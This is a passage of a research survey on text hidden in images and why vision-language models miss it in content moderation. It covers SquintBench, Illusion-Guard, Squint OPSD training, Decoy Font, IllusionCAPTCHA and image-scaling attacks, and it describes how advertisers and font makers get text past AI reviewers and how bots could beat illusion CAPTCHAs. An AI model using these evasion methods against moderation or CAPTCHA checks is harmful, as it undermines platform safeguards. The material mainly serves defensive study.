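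Stronger evidence that the tools matter is that the model's score fell to 22% when the researchers forbade it to use any, close to the 18% it had reached after the first stage of training. Telling other models to transform the image before answering helped less. GPT-5-mini's score rose from 13% to 23%, and that of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 15% to 25%. So some skill in choosing the view seems to come from the training.

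On HC-Bench the model scored 61.2% overall, with 74.1% on text and 48.2% on objects. These scores are far higher than those of larger models in the retest, but its training data included synthetic hidden-text images made with the same family of QR-code tools as HC-Bench, so it had probably been trained on similar pictures. The model resized the image in about two-thirds of cases.

The model was also fairly good at not using tools on easy pictures. It answered 67% of the questions on a standard text-recognition test without one, compared with 14% on HC-Bench. A reviewing model that behaved this way would do most of its extra processing on difficult images. However, training took about 4,600 hours of processor time on specialized AI chips, and a platform that uses someone else's model may not be able to train it.

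### Matching the transformation to the illusion

Thoughtworks calls its system for sorting and transforming illusions Illusion-Guard, and its collection of images Illusion-RFT. The collection combines real examples with many more synthetic ones, covers six types of illusion, and includes both safe and harmful text.

Illusion-Guard works in three steps. A VLM's vision encoder first turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier uses these to estimate the probability of each illusion type:

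p(type | X) = softmax(W·f(X) + b)

X is the picture, f(X) is the encoder's output, and W and b are numbers learned in training. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. The system picks the most likely type and sends the picture to the tool built for that type. The tools connect to the model through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to use outside software.

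The matching tool then transforms the picture. Finally, a vision-language model reads the new version with a prompt written for that type of illusion. The prompt has the model acknowledge the correction, describe the characters it can now see, and give a definite reading.

The table compares the system's accuracy with the highest score among the four VLMs that Thoughtworks trained directly on the collection.

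| Where the text is | What the tool does | Illusion-Guard | Best trained VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| In broad shapes visible from a distance | Shrinks, blurs and raises contrast | 92.08% | 58.3% |
| In the coarse half of a hybrid image | Makes a blurred and a sharpened copy | 87.08% | 60.8% |
| Under a semi-transparent layer | Puts the image on white and on black | 97.92% | 100.0% |
| Behind regular stripes | Removes the frequency of the stripes | 89.58% | 98.3% |
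| In letters squashed in one direction | Rescales the image in that direction | 96.25% | 57.5% |
| In partial outlines | Reduces noise and sharpens edges | 75.42% | 93.3% |

Illusion-Guard did much better on the two types that depend on spatial frequency and on squashed letters, but the best trained VLM did better on the other three. This undercuts the company's conclusion that training can't replace its transformations. A platform might do best by using both training and transformations.

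Thoughtworks gives two averages for its system, 91.46% in the text and 89.72% in the results table. The table's figure is the unweighted average of the six types. The company doesn't explain the higher figure, which could be weighted by the number of images or come from another test.

The comparison with the trained VLMs may not be like for like, either. All of their scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 120 images per type, while Illusion-Guard's scores do so only out of 240. Some of the VLMs also scored below 50% on what should be a choice between safe and unsafe, which would be worse than guessing if the test were balanced. This could be because the VLMs' scores cover only the unsafe images, but that is a guess.

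These are a consultancy's claims about its own product. The model names in the table have reference numbers, which suggests that the account summarizes a longer paper, but Thoughtworks doesn't name one. Without the details of the test, nobody else can properly check the figures.

The company acknowledges several limits. It tested the system mostly on English text, with few real-world samples, and the system can't handle video. The system also judges harm largely from keywords, so it might flag a picture that quotes a slur to condemn it. People designed each tool for a known type of illusion, so the tools may fail on a new type or a mixture.

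### Costs of looking again

The reduced images in the retest used 64 visual tokens each, while the originals in Peng and colleagues' own collection had a median of 400. At those sizes, also sending a reduced copy of every picture would add about 16% to the visual tokens. But the second call also has to repeat the instructions, and a long written policy could easily use more tokens than the picture.

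Putting both copies into one call avoids the repetition but can make the model less accurate. When Peng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B an original together with a reduced copy, its score fell from 86.7% to 52.4% on questions about science diagrams but hardly changed on questions about documents. A platform that uses the same model for other work would therefore want to include the second copy only for moderation.

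Choosing the size is harder, because the reviewer doesn't know in advance how long the hidden text is. A four-letter word that fills the width of a picture needs eight cycles, by the earlier estimate of two cycles per letter. A copy 40 pixels wide can hold 20 cycles, so it keeps the word but loses a 12-letter web address, which needs 24. A larger copy would keep the address, but also more of the scene that hides it.

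The retest results are just as sensitive to size. On what appears to be a subset of 27 AdvOCR images, GPT-6 Astra read 11% of the originals, none of the one-eighth copies and 44% of the 40-pixel copies. Testing only the one-eighth copies would have suggested that shrinking doesn't help. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on HC-Bench, the one-eighth copies worked better.

Using several views makes the choice of view less critical. For the seven-view detector in *Now You See the Hate*, giving all the views equal weight raised balanced accuracy from 79.5% to 89.1%, and learning which views to rely on for each picture raised it to 93.2%. Most of the gain came from having more views. However, the detector has to encode all seven, and it can only match messages already in its library.

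Checking more views also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a model wrongly reports harmful text in 1% of ordinary pictures in any one view, and a platform flags an image if any of seven views triggers a report. If the errors were independent, the platform would flag 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 6.8%, of ordinary pictures, which is 68,000 in a million. Real errors would overlap, so the actual number would be lower, but still higher than with one view.

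None of these tests measures that rate on everyday uploads. Every picture in HC-Bench has hidden content. The seven-view detector wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless illusions that hid digits, but such illusions are rarer than ordinary photographs and harder to judge. Illusion-Guard's classifier must choose one of six illusion types, with no option for "none", so even an ordinary photograph would go through one of the tools. The model would then receive a prompt that presents the photograph as a corrected illusion and asks about its characters. Models given guidance about hidden text have tended to invent some, so this could well produce false alarms.

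A slogan that a model reads in a shrunken copy is a good reason to send the picture to a person, but a picture may still hide something when the model reads nothing, because even the best model in the retest missed two-thirds of the hidden text. Some pictures also need a change that no one thought to include. For example, none of Illusion-Guard's six tools turns an image upside down, as Xu and colleagues' model can.

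## Hidden text found in a working moderation system

Researchers made nearly all the test pictures described so far, so we can't tell from them whether anyone uses hidden text against a real review system. Peng and colleagues collected 1,076 images from a live moderation pipeline, most of them profile photos. The pictures include anime characters, portraits, fantasy figures and neon streets, and their broad shapes spell out web addresses, contact details and slogans. A typical message tells the viewer to search for a website or join a numbered chat group.

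The researchers call this hidden text "squint text" and named the collection SquintBench. The caricatures on 4chan were an inside joke, but much of the text here is advertising that breaks the platform's rules. The advertising works only if strangers notice the text and can copy it exactly, which limits how faint it can be.

### What people and models could read

Six people transcribed all 1,076 images and scored 98.6 on ANLS. For each string, ANLS counts the single-character changes needed to correct the answer, divides by the length of the longer string and subtracts the result from 1. A 10-character web address with one wrong letter therefore scores 0.9, or 90 out of 100. An answer that is more than half wrong scores 0.

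The table shows how five models scored on the original images and on the two kinds of shrunken copy from the HC-Bench retest.

| Model | Original | One-eighth size | 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.33 | 8.13 | 6.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.15 | 27.90 | 44.91 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.26 | 22.41 | 11.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.44 | 34.37 | 66.88 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.50 | 38.22 | 68.60 |

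The 40-pixel copies more than doubled the scores of Gemini and the two Qwen models but halved Claude's. A platform that added a shrinking step that helped one model could make another perform worse.

Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, did best on the originals, partly because it was better at reading Chinese. In 1,035 of the images, the text mixes Chinese characters and Latin letters in roughly equal numbers. When the researchers scored the two scripts separately, Qwen and Claude tied at 33.5 on Latin letters, but Qwen led by 24.3 to 14.3 on Chinese. On this evidence, a platform whose hidden text is mostly in English would have little reason to prefer Qwen to Claude.

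The commercial models also failed in different ways. This table covers the original images on which each model's answer earned nothing.

| Model | Failures | Wrong text | Empty answer | Reply that it could not read or view the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 947 | 365 | 19 | 561 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 816 | 371 | 445 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 744 | 307 | 437 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra's total includes two other replies. Claude and Gemini most often returned an empty answer, which a moderation system can't distinguish from a correct answer for an image with no text. Leaving out the 561 images that GPT-6 Astra replied it couldn't read or view raises its average to about 17, close to Gemini's, although those may have been the harder images. Its low score is therefore an unreliable measure of how well it reads hidden text. Such replies are also safer than empty answers, because software can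 send every one of them to a person.

### How the images were chosen

The gap between people and models may well be smaller for hidden text in general than in this collection. Peng and colleagues describe the images as real model failures, but they don't explain how they found them, how many uploads they searched or which model reviewed them. If images were included because a model had missed their text, that selection partly explains the low model scores. Text that nobody could read would not have been included, which raises the human score.

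The six readers also knew there was something to transcribe, unlike a moderator working through a queue. The paper doesn't make clear whether they helped write the reference transcriptions. If they did, the 98.6 partly measures how well they agreed with their own transcriptions.

SquintBench is good evidence that people have used hidden text on at least one platform and that an automated reviewer missed it. It can't show how common the practice is, and some of the 1,076 images may come from the same few advertisers.

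Other collections suggest the weakness is widespread. In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) hid digits, letters and Chinese characters in generated scenes. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read between 3.3% and 5.2% of them, while ten people averaged 99.0%. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters scored 4.4%, compared with 3.8% for one with 8 billion, so size alone hardly helped. On the real-world images in *ImpText*, the best commercial model scored 35.79%, but that collection also includes stretched and camouflaged lettering, so the figure isn't directly comparable.

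Some hidden words are much easier to read. *GestaltBench* (2026) includes a park scene in which white ornaments on a bench form the word "Faith". GPT-4o, now an old model, read the word when prompted to view the picture as if squinting. The ornaments stand out from the bench as separate objects, like the seashell letters that GPT-4o had read well in an earlier test.

Nobody appears to have published SquintBench scores for newer models such as Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. *MarrBench* (2026) tested all three on classic vision tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.2 out of 100. But tasks such as tracing glands in a medical image or outlining the blocks of a printed page are a poor guide to whether a model can read a slogan hidden in someone's hair.

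### What the vision encoder detects

The cause of the failure is hard to find using real uploads because nobody has matching copies without the hidden text. Peng and colleagues therefore used ControlNet to build SquintCtrl, a synthetic collection that includes 500 pairs of pictures, with hidden text in only one picture of each pair.

The researchers passed these pairs through the vision encoder of Qwen3.5-9B without changing the model. At each of five depths in the encoder, they averaged the features of all the patches and trained a probe to tell which pictures contained text. The probes' AUC, the ranking score given earlier as a percentage, ranged from 0.956 to 0.981, where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers shuffled the labels, it fell to between 0.47 and 0.52.

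ControlNet may leave traces of its own in an image, so the researchers used it to make both pictures in each pair, giving it an all-black map for the one without text. When they bypassed ControlNet for the pictures without text, the AUC rose to between 0.984 and 0.996, presumably because the probe also picked up the difference in how the pictures were made. A platform that trains a detector on ordinary photographs and generated images with hidden text could have the same problem, and might end up with software that flags AI-made pictures in general.

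Identifying the characters was much harder, even though the researchers used only ten Chinese characters and ten Latin letters, in two sets of 500 pictures. The best scores, 0.718 and 0.612, came from the middle of the encoder. The averages over the five depths were 0.676 and 0.581.

The problem is partly that averaging every patch mixes the few that contain strokes with many that don't. Using only the patches that formed the characters raised the best Chinese AUC to 0.774, but this selection could have helped either by directing the probe to the right place or by revealing the character's shape. To test which, the researchers moved the same selection elsewhere in the picture, keeping its shape but losing the strokes. The AUC fell to 0.649, so the selection's shape didn't explain the improvement.

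The paper also tests random patches from the area around the text. These scored 0.684, better than random patches from the whole picture but lower than the 0.718 that averaging everything gave for Chinese. The paper doesn't explain this, so it remains doubtful whether knowing only roughly where the text is helps.

The information was still present after the model merged each block of four neighbouring patches to pass to its language part. Probe results before and after that step differed by at most 0.018.

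### Fine detail, token count and contrast

Earlier studies had shown that shrinking or blurring a picture can help a model read the text in it. Peng and colleagues compared three explanations for this. Fine detail might mask the letters, the large number of visual tokens might spread the model's attention too thinly, or the letters might have too little contrast.

Four results from SquintBench, all for Qwen3.5-9B, bear on the first two.

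| Input | Visual tokens | ANLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original | median 400 | 26.4 |
| Original with a blur | median 400 | 39.3 |
| Original reduced to fewer tokens | 64 | 29.2 |
| The same number of tokens, with a stronger blur | 64 | 67.0 |

Cutting the number of tokens to 64 added less than three points. Removing fine detail while keeping the number of tokens fixed added about 13 points at the full count and nearly 38 at 64 tokens, so fine detail is a major cause.

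The role of the token count is harder to settle. Reducing an image to 64 tokens also averages away some of its detail, so even the small gain in the third row might not come from the lower token count. But the blur helped far more at 64 tokens than at 400, possibly because the blur was stronger, or because a shorter sequence helps once the distracting detail is gone.

Both kinds of shrunken copy used 64 tokens. The 40-pixel copies contained less fine detail, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 68.6 on them, compared with 38.2 on the one-eighth copies.

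Tu and colleagues removed fine detail from each picture, shrank it and pasted it onto a white background of the original size. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters read 3.8% of the characters hidden in realistic scenes without these changes, 44.8% when fine detail was filtered out, and 77.2% with all three steps. The total number of tokens probably stayed the same because the overall image size didn't change. But many of those tokens now covered blank white, so the result doesn't settle whether using fewer tokens for the picture itself helped.

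The researchers also mapped the regions where CLIP's attention was highest. With plain characters on a white background, nearly all of those regions lay on the characters. In the illusions, 59.6% did, rising to 73.7% as the researchers removed fine detail. Attention maps only approximate what a model uses, but these agree with the reading scores.

Contrast is the weakest of the three explanations. Raising contrast without removing detail lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score slightly, to 25.9. A filter that flattened texture but kept strong edges raised the score to 32.2, and reducing each picture to three brightness levels raised it to 37.2, but both methods also remove fine texture.

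When the researchers removed only the middle frequencies, the score fell to 11.2. The letters evidently depend on more than their broadest shapes, as one would expect of templates with sharp edges.

### Training on the original image

Peng and colleagues next gave the unchanged model both the original and a one-eighth copy, and its score rose from 26.50 to 58.96. Adding the small copy also changed the model's mistakes. For a hidden Chinese character meaning "search", its other candidates went from mostly characters that sound similar to characters that look similar, which suggests that the model was relying more on the picture and less on its knowledge of the language.

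A shrunken copy contains no information that the original lacks, so the researchers tried to train the model to use the information already in the original. Their method, Squint OPSD, starts with two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher, whose weights never change, sees the original, a one-eighth-size copy and the correct transcription, while the student sees only the original.

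The student writes its own transcription, one token at a time. At each token, the software compares the probabilities that the two models give to the possible next tokens, and it adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The quantity to minimize is

L(θ) = E_x E_ŷ Σ_t JSD(P_t ‖ S_t)

P_t = p_T(· | x, v, q, h, ŷ_<t)

S_t = p_θ(· | x, q, ŷ_<t)

Here x is the original image, v the shrunken copy, q the instruction and h the correct transcription. ŷ is the student's output, and ŷ_<t is the part generated before step t. P_t and S_t are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token, and θ is the student's weights. The two E's are averages over images and over the student's outputs.

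JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

JSD(P ‖ S) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ S log(S/M), where M = (P + S)/2

Suppose only two characters are possible. If the teacher gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. If the student raises that to 0.8, the divergence falls to about 0.01. In practice, the software compares the student's 100 most likely tokens and groups the rest together.

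Ordinary supervised training would reward the student only for the correct character, whereas the teacher's probabilities also show which wrong characters are plausible. The student also writes its own text during training, so the teacher corrects the mistakes that this student makes, such as starting to report that there is no text.

The 5,905 training examples combined synthetic hidden text, ordinary text-reading tasks and questions about images. At least 1,200 were pictures without text, for which the correct answer was an empty list. None of the complete strings in the synthetic pictures appeared in SquintBench.

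### Results and losses

The trained model scored 88.61 on the original SquintBench images. The table compares it with other ways of using the same model. DAPO is a reinforcement-learning method, which here rewarded accurate transcriptions. The last three columns show scores on general tests of answering questions about documents (DocVQA), reading text (OCRBench, scored out of 1,000) and understanding science diagrams (AI2D).

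| Method | SquintBench | DocVQA | OCRBench | AI2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.50 | 95.93 | 879 | 86.66 |
| No training, with an added small copy | 58.96 | 95.37 | 834 | 52.36 |
| Supervised training | 72.47 | 64.73 | 722 | 85.52 |
| DAPO | 73.55 | 92.31 | 728 | 82.12 |
| Squint OPSD | 88.61 | 92.98 | 833 | 85.33 |

The model also read more of the hidden text in HC-Bench, AdvOCR and Illusory VQA than it had before training. On SquintBench it scored 94.20 for Latin letters and 84.09 for Chinese characters. These averages include partial credit for text with errors, but a web address with one wrong letter won't match a blocklist, so a person would still have to look at some of the pictures.

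The losses on ordinary documents are larger than they first appear, because the points the model missed on DocVQA rose from about 4 in 100 to about 7. Supervised training did far more damage, and changes to the vision encoder were not the cause. When the researchers froze the encoder and trained only the language part this way, the DocVQA score fell even further, to 50.39, while the SquintBench score barely changed. A platform could avoid the problem by keeping a separate copy of the model for moderation.

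That copy would have to be made from the full-size uploads. The trained model's score fell to 49.64 on one-eighth-size copies and 76.12 on 40-pixel copies. A service that shrinks its images before review could lose much of the benefit.

Qwen3.5-9B was the main base model, and the method didn't transfer reliably to others. On InternVL 3.5-8B, it raised the score from 12.07 to 73.37, compared with 60.87 for supervised training. On the smaller Ministral 3-3B, it reached only 12.51, while supervised training reached 48.11. The Ministral teacher often failed to use the answer it had been given, which left little for the student to learn. For example, when given a picture and told that the text was a person's name, it described a book and listed authors.

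### What the teacher contributes

As earlier results indicated, most of the gain requires changes to the vision encoder. The researchers also varied what the teacher saw.

| Teacher's input besides the original | Student's SquintBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.96 |
| Correct transcription | 41.79 |
| Small copy | 54.68 |
| Small copy and wrong transcription | 64.00 |
| Small copy of a different picture, and correct transcription | 78.60 |
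| Small copy and correct transcription | 88.61 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the two inputs complement each other and that each must match the picture. The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. A small copy of the wrong picture provided nearly four-fifths of the gain that the right one did over the transcription alone, and even a wrong transcription was better than none.

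One explanation is that the extra inputs mainly stop the teacher from matching the student's empty answers. The untrained student gave an empty answer for 123 of 256 pictures that contained text. Just before it did so, a teacher with only the correct transcription also ranked the empty answer first in 106 of the 123 cases, compared with 5 for a teacher that also had the small copy. The transcription-only teacher could still use the transcription, since it chose the right next token 98% of the time when the preceding text was already correct.

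Other parts of the method also affected the score. With the same teacher, it fell to 77.57 when the student learned from text the teacher had generated in advance. It fell to 72.67 when the student generated its own text but learned from single correct tokens instead of probabilities. Combining teachers that received copies of different sizes brought no improvement.

The trained model seems to read the hidden characters rather than just guess more often. After training, the AUC for identifying characters rose from 0.718 to 0.975 in Chinese and from 0.612 to 0.779 in Latin script. In another test, the researchers replaced the visual tokens on and around the hidden characters with an average of the background. Accuracy fell from 90.5% to 71.5%, but hardly changed when they replaced the same number of background tokens.

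The model still got 71.5% right with those tokens replaced. Perhaps the encoder had already spread information about the letters to other tokens. The replaced tokens also leave a uniform patch roughly in the shape of the text, and the model might have read some of the letters from that outline.

### False alarms and adaptation

Every image in SquintBench contains text, so it can't measure how often the trained model would report text in an image that has none. Peng and colleagues included pictures without text in the training but report no false-alarm rate for them or for ordinary profile photos. This gap is serious because the method seems to work partly by making the model less likely to answer "no text".

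Invented text may not cause trouble if a platform acts only on strings that look like web addresses, contact details or forbidden slogans, and a person checks whether the string is really in the picture. But the platform would need to know how many checks to expect. *Now You See the Hate* at least reports both kinds of error for its seven-view detector, which made 41 misses and 17 false alarms on 1,170 test images, none of which was an everyday photograph.

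People who profit from hidden text may also change their images once a platform can detect the text. *Now You See the Hate* acknowledges this risk for its own detector, and Peng and colleagues didn't test it. The images in SquintBench came from people who had no reason to evade the trained model.

One of their experiments gives a partial idea of its limits. They hid text in the same 200 scenes at five levels of visibility. At the faintest level, the trained model read 61.5% and the untrained one 59.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. At a clearer level, training raised accuracy from 88.6% to 94.4%. (Both models did far better here than the untrained one had done on real uploads, so this was an easier test.)

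The researchers say that the faintest text had lost most of its strokes, but they don't report how well people could read it. Advertisers would gain nothing by making their text too faint for people to read. But if people could read the faintest text, there is still a range of faintness in which customers can read an address and the trained model can't. Measuring that range would require showing the same faint pictures to people and the model.

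## Decoy Font: text meant for people and not for AI

Advertisers hide text in pictures so that people will read it and software will miss it, and someone writing a private message may want the same. In July 2026 Mixfont, a company that makes fonts and AI tools for designing them, released a free typeface meant to let people share words that AI models misread.

Mixfont's web page *Decoy Font* introduces a typeface with two letters drawn in the same space. Thin, crisp outlines form a decoy letter, and a blurred dark shape behind them forms the real one. In the company's best-known example, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the blurred shapes spell "HAPPY HUMAN". This makes the text a hybrid image, with the real message in the coarse detail.

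On the website, users type a message and a decoy, then download a picture. They can also install a font file and type with it, but the file supplies the decoy letters, so the outlines spell gibberish. According to Dezeen's *Decoy Font protects messages from being read by AI*, some chatbots treat the gibberish as suspicious and offer to help analyse it.

Mixfont promotes the font as a defence against AI scrapers, programs that collect material from the web in bulk. But text typed with the font file is still ordinary text, which anyone can copy and paste. A scraper that reads a web page's code gets the real message, so the decoy works only on software that reads the text from an image.

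### The 2006 private font

Oliva and colleagues had used hybrid images 20 years earlier to stop people reading a screen from a distance. In their private font, the fine detail carries the text and the coarse content is a meaningless texture that resembles writing. People could read the example from less than a metre away but not from about two metres.

The texture is essential because, without it, the text in the fine detail stayed easy to read from relatively far away. The researchers designed the texture to cover the range around three cycles per letter, where Solomon and Pelli had found that noise interferes with letters most.

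The two fonts protect against opposite kinds of observers. A stranger across a café can't read the private font but could easily read a message in Decoy Font. A distant security camera could also read Decoy Font, because it captures too few pixels per letter to show the outlines. A model given a full-size screenshot would probably read the private font more easily than Decoy Font, because the private font's message is in the fine detail.

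Oliva and colleagues also describe a 2002 experiment in which Majaj and colleagues superimposed four letters at different scales. Viewers reported one letter after another as they moved away, but more than one was visible at any time. Decoy Font can produce a similar mixture. In ray__'s thread *Decoy Font*, on the technology forum Hacker News, someone reported reading "SAPPY ROMAN" and "HARPY ROBAN" while holding a phone at an intermediate distance.

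### Screenshots and user reports

Mixfont's evidence that the font works consists of screenshots. Eric Lu, the company's founder, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 a picture with the message "sleep early", and both read the decoy text, "binge shows". Dezeen's article relies on these screenshots.

A journalist independently tested *Ghost Font*, an earlier Mixfont experiment that hides words in a video of moving dots. The dots that form the letters drift upwards and the others move downwards, so no single frame shows the message. The video also contains a still decoy. Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini found only the decoy. That result is weak evidence about Decoy Font, because Decoy Font's message is visible in a still picture.

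Hacker News users got mixed results with Decoy Font. One found that ChatGPT and Gemini could read only "PAY BILLS" in a picture whose message was "DAY DREAM". Another asked GPT, Claude and Gemini for the text in a picture, and all three gave the same answer. When the user mentioned a second, hidden text, GPT-5.6 found it, Gemini found part of it and Claude found nothing. A third said Claude and ChatGPT read both phrases without difficulty.

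In at least one apparent success, the model seems to have made out some of the letters and guessed the rest. When a user asked Gemini Flash whether it could read both messages, it answered "DAY DREAMS" and explained that the two phrases shared the final S. In fact, the S of "BILLS" covers the M of "DREAM".

Dugnutt (2026), in *Decoy is an ambigious font that "hides" from AI*, took the thread as a sign that the font doesn't work very well. Two months later, Thorsberg (2026), in *Designers and Computer Scientists Create New Decoy Fonts That Humans Can Read*, presented the font as something bots can't read. We can't tell from the demonstrations who is right, because users tried different models, pictures and questions, and chose which results to post. One user pointed out that a font's maker could likewise keep adjusting an example until a model failed. In another demonstration, GPT-5.6 Sol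 named Mixfont and Decoy Font in its answer, so it may have found the solution online or seen the name in the screenshot.

### A test with 300 pictures

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, published in September 2026, tested six models on DecoyBench, its collection of 300 Decoy Font pictures with messages averaging about 17 characters. Each model received every picture at 512 by 512 pixels and again at 64 by 64.

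The plain prompt was a request for all the text in the picture. The guided prompt included a description of how each of the two overlapping texts looked, with instructions to read the outlines first, then ignore them and read the shading as if the picture were blurred. The table gives the percentage of texts each model read perfectly with the guided prompt.

| Reader | Outlines, 512 pixels | Shading, 512 pixels | Shading, 64 pixels |
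|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.7 | 1.0 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.3 | 0.3 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.0 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94.0 | 0.0 | 98.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 98.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 98.3 |
| People | 99.7 | 96.3 | 98.7 |

With the plain prompt, no model read any shaded message at the larger size. The guided prompt raised the best score to 3 pictures out of 300. At 64 pixels, where neither people nor models could read the outlines, every model read at least 93.7% of the messages with either prompt. The models can therefore recognize the blurred letters, but the outlines probably prevent this at full size.

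The human scores may be slightly too high. The ten participants had no time limit, and their instructions allowed for more than one text. They also saw pictures at both sizes, so a small copy could have revealed the message in a large one. On Hacker News, several people at first saw only "SORRY ROBOT", and one saw a different phrase first depending on whether they were wearing their reading glasses, so a person who glances at the font may read the decoy too.

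The successes that users reported don't necessarily contradict these results. Several involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which DecoyBench didn't include, and most used two-word messages. A chatbot may also be able to edit the picture before answering, whereas models in the test had to reply with only a transcription. Mixfont itself warns that models with coding abilities may read the intended message despite the decoy.

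Nobody appears to have published DecoyBench results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Peng and colleagues found that all three could read almost none of the unaltered HC-Bench pictures, so these newer models probably share the weakness of those in the table. DecoyBench covers only English and one style of the font, so it doesn't test Lu's suggestion that the technique would work even better in Chinese, where characters are similar in size and shape.

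### What a hint changes for a reviewer

Someone testing Decoy Font knows that the picture contains a message, but a moderation system receives uploads without that information. A model that finds hidden text only when told to look will therefore miss it in routine review. Suppose a model finds every message with a hint and none without one. It will get a perfect score in a test that includes the hint, but if a platform gives the hint for a random 1% of uploads, the model will catch about 1% of the messages.

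Some published tests reveal that a picture has something hidden in it. For a hidden-word picture in *GestaltBench*, the model is told that parts of the scene form letters and is asked which English word they spell. The HC-Bench hints from Li and colleagues even contained the answer. These questions test whether a model can read or confirm a word, but a reviewer first has to notice that a word is there.

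A platform could include a hint with every picture, but models given a hint tend to invent text, and DecoyBench gives a rough idea of how often. At 64 pixels, each picture had only one legible text, yet the guided prompt raised the average number of texts GPT-5.6 Luna reported from 1.01 to 1.39. None of the six models read any of the outlined texts correctly at that size, so most of the additional texts were presumably invented. Claude Sonnet 5's average barely changed, from 1.00 to 1.01. The guided prompt stated that there were two texts, and a more neutral request to check for hidden text might cause fewer errors.

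A general hint may not be enough, either. Mixfont says GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable struggled with Ghost Font until someone told them exactly which technique to look for. A platform can't tell a model what to look for if its staff have never seen the trick.

Decoys also make missed text harder to notice. A second check might catch the omission when a model reports no text in the "OBEY" picture, but "BINGE SHOWS" looks like a successful transcription and gives no sign that the picture needs another look. A moderation system should therefore not treat a fluent reading as proof that it has found all the text.

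### Illusions as a test for bots

Lu suggested using Decoy Font in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. Ding, Ding and colleagues had already built a CAPTCHA from AI-generated illusions in *IllusionCAPTCHA* (2025).

In initial tests, many existing puzzles were either too easy for models or too hard for people. GPT-4o solved 77% of the simplest text puzzles. It did worse on puzzles that required reasoning, such as turning an object to match another, but only 5 of 23 people solved those on the first attempt.

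Each IllusionCAPTCHA picture hides a simple word or a familiar subject in a generated scene, and the user chooses one of four descriptions. One names the hidden content, and the other three describe the surface scene. At least one of these three is long and detailed because the researchers expected models to prefer it.

Ten people who viewed sample pictures identified 83% of the hidden words and 88% of the other hidden subjects. In a test of the whole puzzle, 20 of 23 people (87%) passed on the first attempt and two more on the second. Most of those who failed recognized a television character but didn't know its name. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro identified none of the hidden content in 30 pictures, even with step-by-step prompts, and chose the expected wrong answer every time.

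The puzzle is less secure than the models' complete failure suggests. A program that clicked at random would pass one time in four. Requiring three correct answers in a row would cut that to about 1.6%, but if people passed each round 87% of the time, only about 66% would pass all three. A program that knew the format could also pass without examining the picture, because three of the options describe the same scene and the odd one out is the answer.

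No one seems to have published a retest of IllusionCAPTCHA on newer models. These models do poorly on similar pictures, which suggests that many would still fail if given the original image and a plain question. But a bot's operator, unlike a moderator, knows that every picture hides something and can blur or shrink each one first. Blurring had already let GPT-4o identify most of the hidden animals in *Illusory VQA* from a list, so a bot built to do this could probably have beaten IllusionCAPTCHA from the start.

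*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of ways to protect images and websites from AI, notes that the researchers tested only standard commercial models. It describes such puzzles as not yet ready for everyday use.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, tested seven models on 18 types of CAPTCHA in real use. The models reliably solved puzzles that mainly required recognition and little interaction, about as quickly and cheaply as people. They had more trouble with puzzles that required precise positions, several steps of spatial reasoning or comparisons between video frames. In IllusionCAPTCHA, the user chooses one of four descriptions, which is a simple recognition task once a model can see the hidden content. The puzzle therefore offers little other protection if the illusion fails. Moving text like Ghost Font's might resist models for longer, because a model has to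 compare frames to read it.

### Privacy and moderation

Decoy Font exploits the same weakness in models as the advertisers' pictures, so training a model to read one kind of hidden text is likely to help it read the other. A model can't tell from the shapes of the letters whether the text is a private note or an advertisement that breaks a platform's rules.

Peng and colleagues cite Decoy Font as a product of the same principle but don't report a test on it. Their training did carry over to other collections of hidden text. They have released their code and synthetic training data, restricting access only to the images from the real moderation system. Even if a platform kept its own trained model private, a scraper's operator could train another.

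If models learned to read the font, people who send private messages would lose little, because encryption would still protect them. People who want any stranger to be able to read their work but don't want AI companies to collect it would lose more, because encryption can't help them. Like a moderator without a hint, a scraper that reads each picture once at full size would pick up the decoy.

Even for these people, the protection is limited. A scraper's operator who has heard of the font can get around it by also giving the AI a small copy of each picture. Publishing words as a picture also shuts out blind people who use screen readers, unless the publisher adds a text description, which a scraper can read too. Mixfont says only that the font can deter scraping and casual observation, and that it is "not a guarantee".

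The case for closing the gap therefore seems stronger than the case for preserving it. The font gives its users only weak protection, and they can use encryption instead. Platforms that rely on software to review most uploads have no comparable alternative.

Lu doesn't expect the effect to last, and told Dezeen that AI might read the font easily "in just a few months". He considers the font an important benchmark for tracking that progress. The DecoyBench results, published two months after the font's release, showed almost no progress on full-size pictures, although all six models could already read a 64-pixel copy.

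## Pictures whose content changes when software resizes them

Decoy Font puts two texts in one picture, and viewing size affects which one a reader can make out. Image-scaling attacks exploit the fact that resizing software can produce a copy with different content. *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which people see a sheep in the full-size picture but the model receives a wolf.

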